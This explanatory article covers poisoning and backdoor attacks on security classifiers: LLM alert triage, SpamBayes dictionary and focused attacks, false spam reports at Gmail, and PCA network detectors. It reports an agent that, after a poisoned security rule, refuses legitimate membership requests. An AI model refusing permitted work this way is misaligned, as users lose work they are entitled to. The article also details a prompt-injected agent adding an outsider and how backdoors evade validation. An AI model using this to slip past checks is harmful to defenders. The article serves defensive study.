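# Poisoning and Backdoors in Language Models That Classify Security Alerts Without Human Review

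## Silent classifiers and how they can be poisoned

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and systems that watch an organisation's computers for attacks. Monitoring software usually sends the team far more alerts than its members can read, and most are false alarms. Alert triage means deciding which alerts to investigate and which to dismiss. In the past few years, researchers and security companies have begun to give parts of that job to large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

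A language model gets its behaviour from training, so a person who tampers with the training may be able to change the behaviour. An attacker who targets a model that sorts alerts would want to create a blind spot, a chosen kind of malicious event that the model labels harmless while sorting everything else as before. The damage a blind spot can do depends a good deal on whether anybody looks at the labels. A *silent classifier* is a model whose labels drive an automated pipeline without a person routinely reading or correcting them.

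### The path of one alert

Suppose a web server receives a request from an unfamiliar program, and the program's user agent, the short text it sends to identify itself, matches a detection rule for suspicious user agents. The record goes to the SOC's security information and event management system (SIEM), which collects logs from across the organisation and raises the alert. *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification* (Rieger, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes what usually happens next. A tier 1 analyst judges whether the alert is real and how urgent it is. If it looks real, the analyst passes it to tier 2; otherwise the analyst closes it and it goes no further. Tier 2 analysts investigate in depth and compare the alert with known traces of attackers. Tier 3 analysts mostly hunt for undiscovered weaknesses, but they also take over cases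 that tier 2 can't resolve.

The language model takes the place of the tier 1 analyst. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) includes a small prototype of this setup. Software first adds context to the alert: how important the affected machine is and what threat intelligence exists about it. A locally run model then decides whether to escalate or close the alert and gives a reason. One alert it closed was for a suspicious user agent like the one above. The alert came from a machine that automatically builds and tests software, and there was no other sign of malice, so closing it seems right. The model caught every malicious alert in the test, while a set of fixed rules caught 75% of them, but the test had only six alerts, all synthetic, so the difference was one alert.

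The prototype logs its decisions, so a person could in principle go back and read why the user agent alert was closed. It is unclear whether anyone would, since the model is meant to spare people that reading. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on triage by several cooperating language models, reports that a large SOC often receives tens of thousands of alerts a day. It cites research in which close to 99% of alerts were false and industry reports that put the share at 40–45%, a gap so wide that the two figures probably measure different things. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) bases its poisoning experiment on a scenario in which the team can discard about 90% of alerts.

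Human analysts already missed incidents before language models began classifying alerts. According to *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026), analysts facing too many alerts can often investigate only a limited number of them, and real incidents go unnoticed.

Language models may also not be the best tool for the job. Rieger and colleagues gave eight of them 178 hand-labelled alerts, and several caught most of the real ones. But a linear support vector machine, a much older and lighter method, had the best overall score at telling real alerts from false ones. When the language models also had to assign priorities, they raised a great many false alarms. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes reliable first-tier triage by such models as still largely unexplored.

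### The missing-label problem

If the model escalates a harmless event, an analyst spends a few minutes on the case, finds nothing and closes it, leaving a corrected label that can be used in the next round of training. But no analyst reviews a malicious event that the model closes. The database records it as harmless, and that label stays wrong unless the intrusion is discovered some other way and someone traces it back to the alert.

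That other route can be slow. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the intrusions that Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigated during 2025. The victim found the first evidence in 52% of them, an outside party told the victim in 34%, and the attackers did so in the remaining 14%, since in ransomware cases they have reason to announce themselves. The median intrusion went unnoticed for 14 days, but the median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean workers hired under false pretences. These figures cannot include intrusions that nobody has found yet, which are the kind a planted blind spot would be meant to produce.

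So the training data for a triage model is missing labels where they matter most, on real attacks. Labels are scarce even without an adversary. *Automated False Positive Filtering for esNetwork Alerts* (2022) describes an attempt to build a filter for network alerts using labels recovered from comments that analysts had left on their filtering rules. This yielded labels for about 10% of roughly 10,000 alert signals, and confirmed attacks were scarcer still.

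Fraud detection has a version of the same problem. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes investigators who stop fraud by hand and thereby produce new labels for training the model. It cites a finding on credit card data that the model improved most when investigators checked the transactions it already rated most likely to be fraudulent. That rule is sensible against ordinary fraud but about the worst available against a planted blind spot, because the tampered model gives the chosen events a low score and they never reach an investigator. The paper favors sending investigators the cases where the model is most uncertain, but a tampered model may not be uncertain about the chosen events either. Fraud teams can also rely on customers to notice strange charges on their cards, while a SOC has no equally dependable source of complaints.

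Much of the theory of attacks on machine learning assumes that the learner can get true labels for its training data. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) makes this assumption, and suggests, for instance, labeling data by hand or watching what an input does to a test system. A silent classifier has no such source of labels for the events it dismisses. The same paper observes that users who detect a failure may abandon the system, and that an undetected failure can carry greater risks.

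### Poisoning, backdoors and the Berkeley taxonomy

Poisoning means tampering with a model's training data or training process to change its later behaviour. The earliest known case dates from 2006 and involved software that generated signatures for computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's vocabulary of such attacks.

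A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The idea entered the literature in 2017 with image classifiers. Researchers added a small patch to some training pictures and changed their labels to a class of the researchers' choosing. The classifier learned to put any picture with the patch into that class.

In that experiment the tampered examples carried false labels, which a careful reader of the training data might spot. Clean-label poisoning avoids this risk because every tampered example carries its correct label. It also suits attackers who can add training examples but can't choose their labels. Vassilev and colleagues give malware classifiers as an example. Anyone can submit a file to a threat intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or other outside methods determine its label. Clean-label backdoors typically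 need more tampered examples to work, and Vassilev and colleagues consider them the more realistic threat.

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) sets out a still-useful taxonomy of attacks on learning systems, using a network intrusion detector as the running example. The group, based at the University of California, Berkeley, expanded it in a longer paper submitted in 2008 and published in 2010. The taxonomy classifies attacks by three properties.

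- *Influence.* A causative attack alters the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and looks for inputs that the finished model already gets wrong.
- *Security violation.* An integrity attack causes misses, so that hostile input gets through. An availability attack makes the system unusable, and in the later version of the taxonomy it usually does so through false alarms.
- *Specificity.* A targeted attack concerns one particular input or a few. An indiscriminate attack concerns a broad class of them. The authors treat this as a sliding scale.

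Three questions with two options each give eight classes of attack. For example, a spammer who disguises the wording of a message to get past a spam filter mounts an exploratory integrity attack. Someone who trains the filter to block a company's legitimate mail mounts a causative availability attack.

A backdoor in a triage model is causative, since it works through training, and it violates integrity, since it is meant to make the model miss malicious events. Its specificity is somewhere in the middle, because the trigger can hide any malicious event the attacker later chooses, but the model treats events without the trigger normally. The Berkeley group also described attacks as games. In the causative game, the attacker makes one choice that shapes the training data and another that shapes the data the trained classifier later receives, and a backdoor needs both. Vassilev and colleagues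 call backdoors the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and later inputs. This requirement helps defenders slightly, because tampering with the training set achieves nothing unless the attacker can later get the trigger into an alert. It is unclear how much it helps, because security tools record what intruders do, which gives intruders some control over what an alert contains.

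Prompt injection is a different attack, in which someone hides instructions in text that a language model will process. Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence inside a log entry can act on the model as if the operator had written it. From outside, prompt injection and a backdoor may look alike, because in both cases an odd string goes in and the label "harmless" comes out. But prompt injection leaves the model unchanged. It is an exploratory attack in the Berkeley sense, and an untampered copy of the same model would be just as exposed. A backdoor is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, so replacing the model with an untampered one removes it. Filtering instructions out of incoming data is one of the measures that Vassilev and colleagues list against prompt injection, but it offers little protection against a backdoor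 trigger, which need not be an instruction.

### Four places to tamper

Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model and uses the most data, much of it scraped from the public web, which nobody fully controls. Publishers of large datasets sometimes distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content itself. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and change what they serve. An attacker at this stage is far removed from any particular SOC, and the developers will train the model further before a SOC installs it.

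Fine-tuning adapts the pretrained model to a task with a much smaller set of examples. For triage, these might be old alerts and their verdicts. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than they have studied tampering with the web.

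Many organisations download a model that someone else has trained, and may not fine-tune it themselves. The supplier can then be the attacker, controlling both the training data and the training process, while the organisation sees only the finished weights. Further fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor, since researchers have built some that persist through it.

The remaining way to poison a classifier is through feedback. A triage model that never changes becomes outdated as its network changes, so its operators have reason to retrain it on recent decisions. *REFINE* (2026) presents a set of language-model agents that adapt to an organisation using its real alerts and feedback on how past alerts were resolved. Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 that continuous training gives an adversary the chance to steer a learner, and that gradual steering may be hard to detect. Vassilev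 and colleagues cite the example of attack detectors in industrial plants, which often retrain on operating data to follow slow changes in the equipment. An attacker who imitates faulty sensor readings during retraining can teach the detector to overlook a real attack later.

If a silent classifier's verdicts go back into its training data without human review, every malicious event it dismisses becomes a training example labeled harmless. An attacker would not need access to the training set to poison it and could simply wait for these errors to accumulate.

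### Measuring an attack on 10,000 alerts

Studies of poisoning report a few measures, but the most familiar one is nearly useless here. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, of which 100 are malicious, and 5 of the malicious ones contain a trigger. An untampered classifier catches all 5 alerts with the trigger, misses 10 of the other 95 malicious alerts, and wrongly flags 200 of the 9,900 harmless ones. A backdoored classifier makes the same errors and also misses the 5 alerts with the trigger.

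| Measure | What it counts | Untampered | Backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct labels among all 10,000 alerts | 97.90% | 97.85% |
| Clean accuracy | Correct labels among the 9,995 alerts without the trigger | 97.90% | 97.90% |
| False positive rate | Harmless alerts wrongly flagged | 2.02% | 2.02% |
| False negative rate | Malicious alerts labelled harmless | 10% | 15% |
| Attack success rate | Alerts with the trigger that receive the label the attacker wants | 0% | 100% |

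The attack works every time and lowers accuracy by 0.05 percentage points, a drop too small for anyone to investigate. Accuracy is also a poor measure of triage performance, since a program that labels every alert harmless would score 99% on this batch, more than either classifier.

Recall, which is one minus the false negative rate, is a better measure because it falls from 90% to 85%. But with only 100 malicious alerts in a batch, chance alone would typically move recall by around four points from one batch to the next, so a single five-point fall is weak evidence. This also assumes that the SOC knows the true label of every alert, and the 5 additional missed attacks are the ones whose labels it is least likely to know. *REFINE* rightly treats recall on high-risk alerts as a hard constraint and widens automatic closure only while recall does not fall, but this check can count only the attacks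 that someone has labelled.

Ordinary validation, in which developers hold back some labelled data and test the model on it, has the same problem. If they drew 1,000 of these alerts at random, there would be a 59% chance that the sample contained none of the 5. If they collected the validation data before the attacker first used the trigger, the chance would be 100%. Attackers choose rare triggers deliberately because, as Vassilev and colleagues specify, a trigger that was common in normal operation would disturb the model's everyday performance and make users suspicious. By contrast, poisoning that aims to wreck a model altogether usually shows up in the standard metrics. Barreno and colleagues suggested in 2006 that defenders keep a special test set of known intrusions and variants of them, and treat an unusual number of misses after training as a warning. That could expose a broad causative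 attack, but it would expose a backdoor only if some of the test intrusions happened to contain the trigger.

The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has tampered with, so 10 altered examples among 10,000 make a rate of 0.1%. As Barreno and colleagues recount, Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that an attacker with arbitrary control over a fraction β of the training examples can, in general, prevent a learner from reliably keeping its error rate within ε whenever β ≥ ε/(1 + ε). The 5 hidden alerts are an error of 0.05%, for which the formula gives a β of just under 0.05%, or about 5 examples in every 10,000. The theorem concerns the worst case and total error, so it can't be used to calculate how many examples a particular backdoor would take, but it does mean that a general guarantee against errors this rare would require training data almost entirely free of tampering.

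## SpamBayes and Gmail: poisoning spam filters

Spam filters sorted mail with little supervision long before language models sorted alerts, and the filters' mistakes can also go unnoticed. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen reported in *The War Against Spam*, a 2007 workshop paper about Gmail, that many users rarely looked in their spam folder. Filters also have to keep retraining because spam keeps changing, and they retrain on mail that anyone can send.

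In 2008, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, described attacks on SpamBayes, an open-source filter with over 700,000 downloads. The attacks used the training data to make the filter block legitimate mail. In the Berkeley taxonomy, which some of the group had also written, these are causative availability attacks. A blind spot is the opposite error, because it lets malicious input through. The SpamBayes attacks are still a useful example because the filter's arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand, and the group's proposed defence has a weakness that also applies to backdoors.

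### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes gives each message one of three labels: spam, legitimate (the literature says "ham") or unsure. It splits the message into tokens, which are mostly words but also include pieces of web addresses and headers. It records whether a word occurs and ignores how often. For each word w, it computes a raw spam score from the training mail:

P(w) = a / (a + b)

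Here a is the fraction of spam messages that contain the word, and b is the fraction of legitimate messages that contain it. If half the training set is spam, P(w) is the share of messages containing the word that are spam.

The raw score is unreliable for rare words. A word that has occurred once, in a spam message, would get the maximum score of 1 and could dominate the verdict on any later email that contained it. SpamBayes therefore pulls the score towards a neutral value:

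f(w) = s/(s + N(w)) · x + N(w)/(s + N(w)) · P(w)

N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word, x is the neutral value and s is the strength of the pull. The defaults are x = 0.5 and s = 1, according to Nelson's 2010 doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, which extends the 2008 work.

Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a certain word has appeared in two legitimate messages and no spam. Its raw score is 0, and its adjusted score is (1/3)(0.5) + (2/3)(0), or 0.167. Then one spam message containing the word enters the training set. One in three messages with the word is now spam, so the raw score is about 1/3, and the adjusted score is (1/4)(0.5) + (3/4)(1/3), or 0.375. The same calculation for two other words, and for larger numbers of attack messages, gives these scores:

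| Earlier appearances of the word | No attack | 1 attack message | 10 attack messages | 101 attack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| 2 legitimate messages, no spam | 0.167 | 0.375 | 0.807 | 0.976 |
| 1,000 legitimate messages, 200 spam | 0.167 | 0.168 | 0.174 | 0.228 |

The second and third words start with the same score, but one attack message more than doubles the rare word's score and hardly changes the common word's. Rare words are so the easiest to poison, but they are also less likely to appear in any particular email, which limits what an attacker gains from poisoning them.

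To score a whole message E, SpamBayes combines the scores of its words with a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for pooling independent tests:

H(E) = 1 − χ²(−2 Σ log f(w))

I(E) = (1 + H(E) − S(E)) / 2

Here χ² is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, where n is the number of words in the sum. S(E) has the same formula as H(E), with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w). H(E) is close to 1 when the words look like spam, and S(E) is close to 1 when they look legitimate. The final score I(E) therefore runs from 0 for legitimate mail to 1 for spam. By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if it scores up to 0.15, spam if it scores above 0.9, and unsure in between. It uses at most 150 words, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and ignores any with scores between 0.4 and 0.6.

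A very short email with only two words that affect its score, both like the rare word in the table, scores 0.09 and reaches the inbox. After the filter trains on one attack message containing both words, the email scores 0.33 and its label changes to unsure. Ten such messages raise the score to 0.89, just below the spam threshold, and 101 raise it above 0.99. Most emails have far more words that affect their score, so an attacker has to raise the scores of many words at once.

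Nelson and colleagues point out that adding a word to an attack message does not change the score of any other word, so the attacker loses nothing by adding more. Nelson traces this weakness to the filter's design, which assumes that words are independent of one another and that only the words present in a message are evidence about it.

### The dictionary attack and the focused attack

In their 2008 experiments, Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker could send email that the victim would later use for training. The attacker could write any message body but could not choose the headers, and every attack message entered the training set labeled "spam". That label was correct, since the messages were unsolicited mail from strangers. The attacks are therefore an early case of clean-label poisoning, and a person who checked every label by hand would have found no errors. Nelson and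 colleagues set aside the possibility that a user might find and delete attack messages in the training mail.

In the dictionary attack, each attack message contains a huge number of ordinary words. Training on these messages raises the words' spam scores, which in turn raises the scores of later legitimate mail that contains many of them. The researchers tested this on a public collection of 92,189 emails based on the Enron corpus. They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 of these, half of them spam, and added increasing numbers of attack messages. One version of the attack used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words in postings to Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, which included slang and common misspellings.

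With 101 attack messages, or 1% of the training set, the Usenet version made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. When Nelson repeated the experiment for the thesis, the Usenet version reached 37% and the English dictionary version 18%. An idealised attack, with every possible word in every message, reached 96%. These figures count legitimate mail that the filter labelled either spam or unsure. Counting both seems fair, because users get little benefit from the filter if they must search the unsure folder for real mail.

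The 1% figure makes the attack look smaller than it was. A poisoning rate counts examples, which can mislead when they differ greatly in size, and these attack messages were enormous. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that 204 messages from the Usenet version, about 2% of the total, contained 6.4 times as many tokens as the entire original training set. At that rate, the 101 messages would have supplied about three-quarters of the tokens in the poisoned set.

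Nelson concluded that limiting message length would not fully solve the problem. Fewer than 1% of the legitimate messages in the collection had more than 5,000 tokens, and the attack messages were far longer than that. But many attachments had been removed from the collection, so real mail may be longer.

The focused attack targets a single email that the victim has not yet received. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to keep a competitor's bid from reaching a client. The contractor sends the client spam containing words likely to appear in the bid, such as the names of the competitor's products and employees. Training on this spam raises the scores of those words, so the filter diverts the bid when it arrives. The spam messages can be of ordinary length because they need to affect only one email.

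To test this, the researchers chose 20 legitimate emails as targets and added 300 attack messages to a training set of 5,000. (The paper lists this as 16% of the original set, but 300 out of 5,000 is 6%.) When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in a target, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. With 100 attack messages and half of the words guessed, it changed for 32%.

The thesis reports a much stronger effect. Nelson used a training set of 10,000 emails, gave the attacker a fixed half of each target email's words, and excluded targets of 100 tokens or fewer. With 101 attack messages, the filter misclassified the targets more than 90% of the time. Nelson considers the later set-up more accurate. The success rate nearly tripled when the experimenters changed how they modelled guessing and which emails they picked, which is a reason not to rely on any single success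 rate.

Both attacks cause false alarms, which a user may notice because mail goes missing. The thesis also describes a third attack, which makes the filter miss the attacker's spam. The attack messages enter training as legitimate mail, and each combines the body of an ordinary email with header fields from the spam that the attacker plans to send later. Before the attack, SpamBayes misclassified about 10% of that spam. When attack messages made up 1% of the training set, it misclassified more than 80%, while other spam and legitimate mail were almost unaffected.

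The header fields worked much like a backdoor trigger, seven years before the idea appeared in research on image classifiers. Nelson found this attack less convincing than the other two because it depends on users mistaking the messages for legitimate mail or not bothering to correct the filter before it retrains. When a classifier handles security alerts without human review, its mistakes normally go uncorrected.

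### Reject On Negative Impact

Nelson and colleagues proposed two defences. The simpler one recalculates the two thresholds from the data, assuming that a dictionary attack raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail together without changing their order. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam class, but it labelled almost all spam as unsure, even when attack messages were only 1% of the training set, so users would have had to sort the spam themselves.

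The other defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each message before the filter trains on it. The defender trains two small filters, one with the message and one without, and compares their errors on a labelled validation set. If the message noticeably increases the errors, the defender leaves it out of the training set.

In the first test, the researchers drew a training set of 20 messages and a validation set of 50, and repeated the draw five times. On average across the draws, each dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate emails that the filter recognised by at least 6.8, while each ordinary spam message reduced it by at most 4.4. With any cut-off between those two numbers, RONI caught every dictionary message and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages.

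The larger test in the thesis found some drawbacks. Nelson used training and validation sets of 100 messages each and set the cut-off from the variation among ordinary messages. RONI again caught every dictionary message, but it also rejected 2.8% of harmless legitimate mail and 3.1% of ordinary spam. After RONI removed these messages, the filter recognised 95% of legitimate mail, down from about 98%, and 87% of spam, up from 80%. The gain on spam suggests that some ordinary messages were making the filter less accurate. RONI also needs a lot of computing, since the defender trains several filters to judge one message. It may also slow the filter's learning, because the first examples of a new kind of spam can look harmful too.

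RONI mostly failed against the focused attack. In the 2008 test, it could not distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary ones. In the thesis, it caught 7% of attack messages when the attacker knew a tenth of the target's words and 25% when the attacker knew every word. Even at the higher detection rate, 79% of the target emails were still not classified as legitimate.

Nelson and colleagues explain that a dictionary message makes the filter less accurate on all sorts of mail, including the mail in the validation set, while a focused message affects how it classifies one email that has not yet arrived. Even if that email were among the 50 validation messages, misclassifying it would reduce the number of correct classifications by only one, and training on ordinary spam could reduce it by more than four. RONI would have to reject a good deal of ordinary mail to catch a loss that small.

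RONI misses backdoors for the same reason. Unless the validation set contains inputs with the trigger, the filter trained with the tampered example performs as well as the one trained without it. Souly and colleagues note that standard evaluations of language models can miss backdoors in the same way. RONI also tests examples one at a time, so if a backdoor needs many tampered examples to work, a single one may have no measurable effect, even on inputs with the trigger.

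*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) lists RONI as a defence against indiscriminate poisoning and describes a later version for targeted attacks, tRONI, which checks whether the classifier misclassifies the attacker's targets. To use tRONI, the defender has to know the targets beforehand. For a backdoor, that would mean knowing the trigger, and a defender who knew the trigger could search the training data for it.

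### False "not spam" reports

For years it was unclear whether any spammer had tried to poison a filter. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) examined the common claim that spammers could do so by padding their messages with random innocent words. One company selling spam protection argued that the padding would also cause false alarms, because the filter would learn to associate the innocent words with spam when users corrected it. When the SpamBayes results appeared, Mason (2008), in a post to the SpamBayes mailing list titled *interesting paper*, compared them to a very similar attack from 2004 and noted that spammers did not seem to have used it since. Mason thought the RONI defense might be worth implementing anyway. Nelson later collected several real emails that looked like dictionary or focused attacks. They were full of unconnected words and advertised nothing,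 but too few had arrived to poison a large commercial filter.

Spammers have attacked large filters through the labels that users give messages. An email service can feed users' "spam" and "not spam" votes back into its filter, and a spammer who controls accounts on the service can vote too. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of these votes at a large web mail provider. They found that spammers were using networks of compromised accounts to vote "not spam" on their own messages, so that their sending addresses could stay in use for longer. Existing methods for finding compromised accounts could not detect this. The researchers' method, which looked for clusters of accounts, identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

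*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview based on Google's work against abuse, reports that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to skew Gmail's filter by reporting massive amounts of spam as not spam. There were at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say how many false reports there were or whether any of the attempts worked, so this is good evidence that attackers try to poison deployed classifiers, but we can learn little from it about how often they succeed.

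The overview recommends three countermeasures. The first is to limit how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply, for instance by capping the number of examples from each user or giving each further example less weight. This works against a few very active accounts but would do less against a network like the one Ramachandran and colleagues found, where 1.1 million accounts could send one report each. Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor proposed a related safeguard, a system that bases trust in users on their record of reporting spam. However, an attacker who takes over an honest person's account could inherit a good record built up over years.

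Neither idea transfers easily to a SOC. Gmail has enough honest users to dilute the labels of a dishonest one, but the verdicts that train a triage model may come from a few analysts, or from the model itself.

Another of Bursztein's countermeasures is to compare each newly trained filter with its predecessor before relying on it. Engineers can run both on the same live traffic while acting only on the old one's verdicts, try the new one on a fraction of the traffic, or test it on past data. This is useful for a silent classifier because nobody needs to know the correct labels. In the previous section's example of 10,000 alerts, the backdoored classifier dismissed five alerts that the untampered one caught. An analyst who reviewed the alerts on which the two models disagreed would find those five.

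Comparing the old and new models' verdicts reveals a backdoor only if the old model is free of it and the traffic already contains the trigger, which an attacker can withhold until the attack. Ordinary retraining also changes many verdicts, so five suspicious changes might be among hundreds of harmless ones.

The remaining countermeasure is a fixed test set of attacks and normal content, which Bursztein calls a golden dataset. A new filter must classify these examples accurately before it goes into service. If false reports had taught Gmail's filter to accept a well-known type of spam, examples of that spam in the test set would expose the damage. Like the set of known intrusions that Barreno and colleagues suggested, the test set would miss a backdoor unless some of its examples happened to contain the trigger. Unlike RONI, it also can't identify the harmful training examples.

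### Feedback as a correction and as a way in

A spam filter has to keep learning from its users, even though stopping would be the simplest defense against poisoning. Taylor and colleagues wrote that the source and content of spam could change by the hour during a concerted campaign, and that both the filter's learned rules and its reputation scores for senders relied heavily on users reporting spam. In 2007, they worried that too few users reported it.

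Gmail users report only the spam filter's mistakes, so engineers have to pick examples of correct verdicts from the messages that nobody reported. Suppose a new form of spam gets past the filter and fewer than half of the recipients report it. If the engineers treat the unreported messages as legitimate, most copies of the new spam enter the training data with the wrong label. To limit this mislabeling, Google used rules of thumb, along with learning methods that need relatively few labels.

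That failure can happen without an attacker. A classifier that runs without human review is more exposed to it than Gmail, whose users at least report the spam it lets through. Cutting off whatever feedback the classifier does get would protect it from false reports but would also make its existing errors permanent.

People can also use reporting and rating systems to attack legitimate content. Bursztein gives the example of a group of 4chan users who left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017. Bursztein advises operators never to let feedback trigger a penalty directly, but first to judge whether it is authentic and combine it with other evidence. This is sound advice for a SOC too, but following it brings back some of the human work that automatic triage is supposed to save.

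Noor and Jiang found a similar weakness in Self-Evolving Defense (SED), a system that learns without any user reports, in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (November 2026). SED protects AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as chat software and act on a person's behalf. After an agent finishes a task, a second model judges whether the agent did anything harmful. If it did, SED writes a security rule, stores it and applies it to later tasks.

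The researchers set up one successful prompt injection in a simulated workplace. The agent read a text with a hidden instruction and followed it, adding an outsider to a private channel. SED correctly classified this as harmful, but the rule it wrote was often too broad. The rule treated membership changes in general as suspicious, when the problem was that the instruction came from an untrusted source. The agent then began refusing requests from users who were allowed to add or invite people.

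In ten runs with an agent based on Nvidia's Nemotron model, success on legitimate membership tasks fell from 50 out of 50 to 18 out of 50. In a second set of ten runs, success was 52%, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the agent refused at least one legitimate request in every poisoned run in both sets. Unrelated tasks were unaffected, and SED still blocked all 60 attempts at the original injection. One episode was enough, and further ones did not make the rule broader. Success recovered to roughly 60–65% as the agent did more harmless work, but the rule stayed in memory.

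This closely resembles the attacks on SpamBayes because the damaging example had the correct label and the learner generalised too broadly from it. Here too, the harm can arise without an attacker. Noor and Jiang saw the judging model misclassify some legitimate but sensitive actions as harmful, such as adding a colleague from the same organisation, and SED could then learn a needless restriction. They did not measure how often this happens.

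The attack also works only if the injection succeeds against the agent. The researchers reproduced it with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, though less consistently. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 resisted the injections, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from.

Two repairs helped. The first gives SED both the harmful example and a similar harmless one when it writes the rule. The second tests each proposed rule on newly generated legitimate requests of the same kind, and narrows the rule if it would block them. With Nemotron, success rose from 52% to 82% with the harmless example and to 88% with the test. With gpt-oss-120b, it rose from 44% to 72% with the harmless example and to 60% with the test. Some refusals persisted even when the rule was correctly worded, because the agent applied it too cautiously.

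Like RONI, the second repair measures the effect of a lesson before accepting it. But it builds its test cases around the particular rule, so it can detect harm that a general validation set would miss. This is possible because SED's rules are in plain language, so a tester can read them to see where to look. The tester would have no such guide for a classifier that stores what it has learned only in its weights.

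Noor and Jiang also tried five more direct ways of corrupting SED's learning, none of which worked. Some, such as burying a useful rule under other memories, could have made it miss attacks, as a planted blind spot does. Another used forged records to try to make the judge conclude that harm had occurred when it had not. The paper also cites results for another learning defence, Membrane, where poisoning mostly caused needless refusals. With a fifth of Membrane's memory poisoned, the success rate of attacks rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%, while refusals of legitimate requests rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. The paper's own tests were small, with ten forged records and three attempts to split a harmful act into innocent-looking steps, and covered only SED, with one model as its judge.

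## Network anomaly detectors that learn what is normal

Unlike spam filters, which learn from labels that people supply, many network intrusion detectors learn without labels. They build a model of ordinary traffic and raise an alarm when new traffic departs from it. Operators retrain them regularly, usually on traffic the detectors did not flag. Analysts may look at the alarms, but nobody routinely looks at the traffic that passed as normal, and in this respect the detectors were an early example of classification without human review.

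The worm-signature software in the 2006 attacks also learned from traffic that no person had labelled. One such program, Polygraph, took traffic that another system had marked as suspicious, found strings of bytes that the samples shared, and combined them into a signature for recognising the worm. The other system sometimes marked harmless traffic by mistake, so the designers made their programs tolerate some noise. But *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) showed that an attacker could still keep Polygraph from producing an accurate signature by getting specially made harmless traffic into the suspicious pool.

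*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) describes another attack, in which the attacker adds irrelevant strings to the worm samples that Polygraph learns from. Polygraph then generates a signature that requires those strings, so it misses later copies of the worm that lack them. This is clean-label poisoning because every sample does come from the worm.

### Normal and residual traffic

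The same group's main case study was a detector for backbone networks, which carry traffic between cities. A backbone operator can easily measure how much traffic crosses each link, but not how much travels from each entry point to each exit point. A denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with traffic, adds traffic to every link on its route, but on a busy network the increase on any one link may look like an ordinary fluctuation. In 2004, Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed examining all the links together with a standard statistical method called principal component analysis (PCA).

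Nelson, whose thesis also covers this work, describes the method on Abilene, an American research network with 12 nodes. Abilene had 54 links, counting each direction separately and including the links in and out of each node. Measurements taken every five minutes therefore gave 54 numbers each time, which can be treated as a point in 54-dimensional space. Traffic on many links rises and falls together, so the points fill only part of this space. PCA finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. On Abilene, four directions captured most of the variation.

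The detector treats variation along those four directions as normal. The rest is the residual, and the detector raises an alarm if the residual's squared length exceeds a threshold.

A network with only two links, A and B, shows how extra traffic can mislead the detector. If traffic on both links rises and falls together, with a standard deviation of 10 units on each, the measurements plotted against each other lie on a line at 45 degrees. This is the direction of greatest variance, which the detector treats as normal. An attack that adds 20 units to link B alone moves the measurement off the line and leaves a residual of 14.1 units. But if someone adds a randomly varying amount of traffic to link B throughout the training period, the points spread out along B's axis and the direction of greatest variance tilts towards it.

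| Standard deviation of the extra traffic on link B | Angle between the normal direction and B's axis | Residual left by a 20-unit attack on link B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45° | 14.1 |
| 10 | 32° | 10.5 |
| 20 | 13° | 4.6 |

If the alarm goes off at a residual of 12, the detector catches the attack in the first row and misses the same attack in the other two. (The example keeps the threshold fixed, whereas the real detector recalculates it from the poisoned data.)

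### The Abilene experiment

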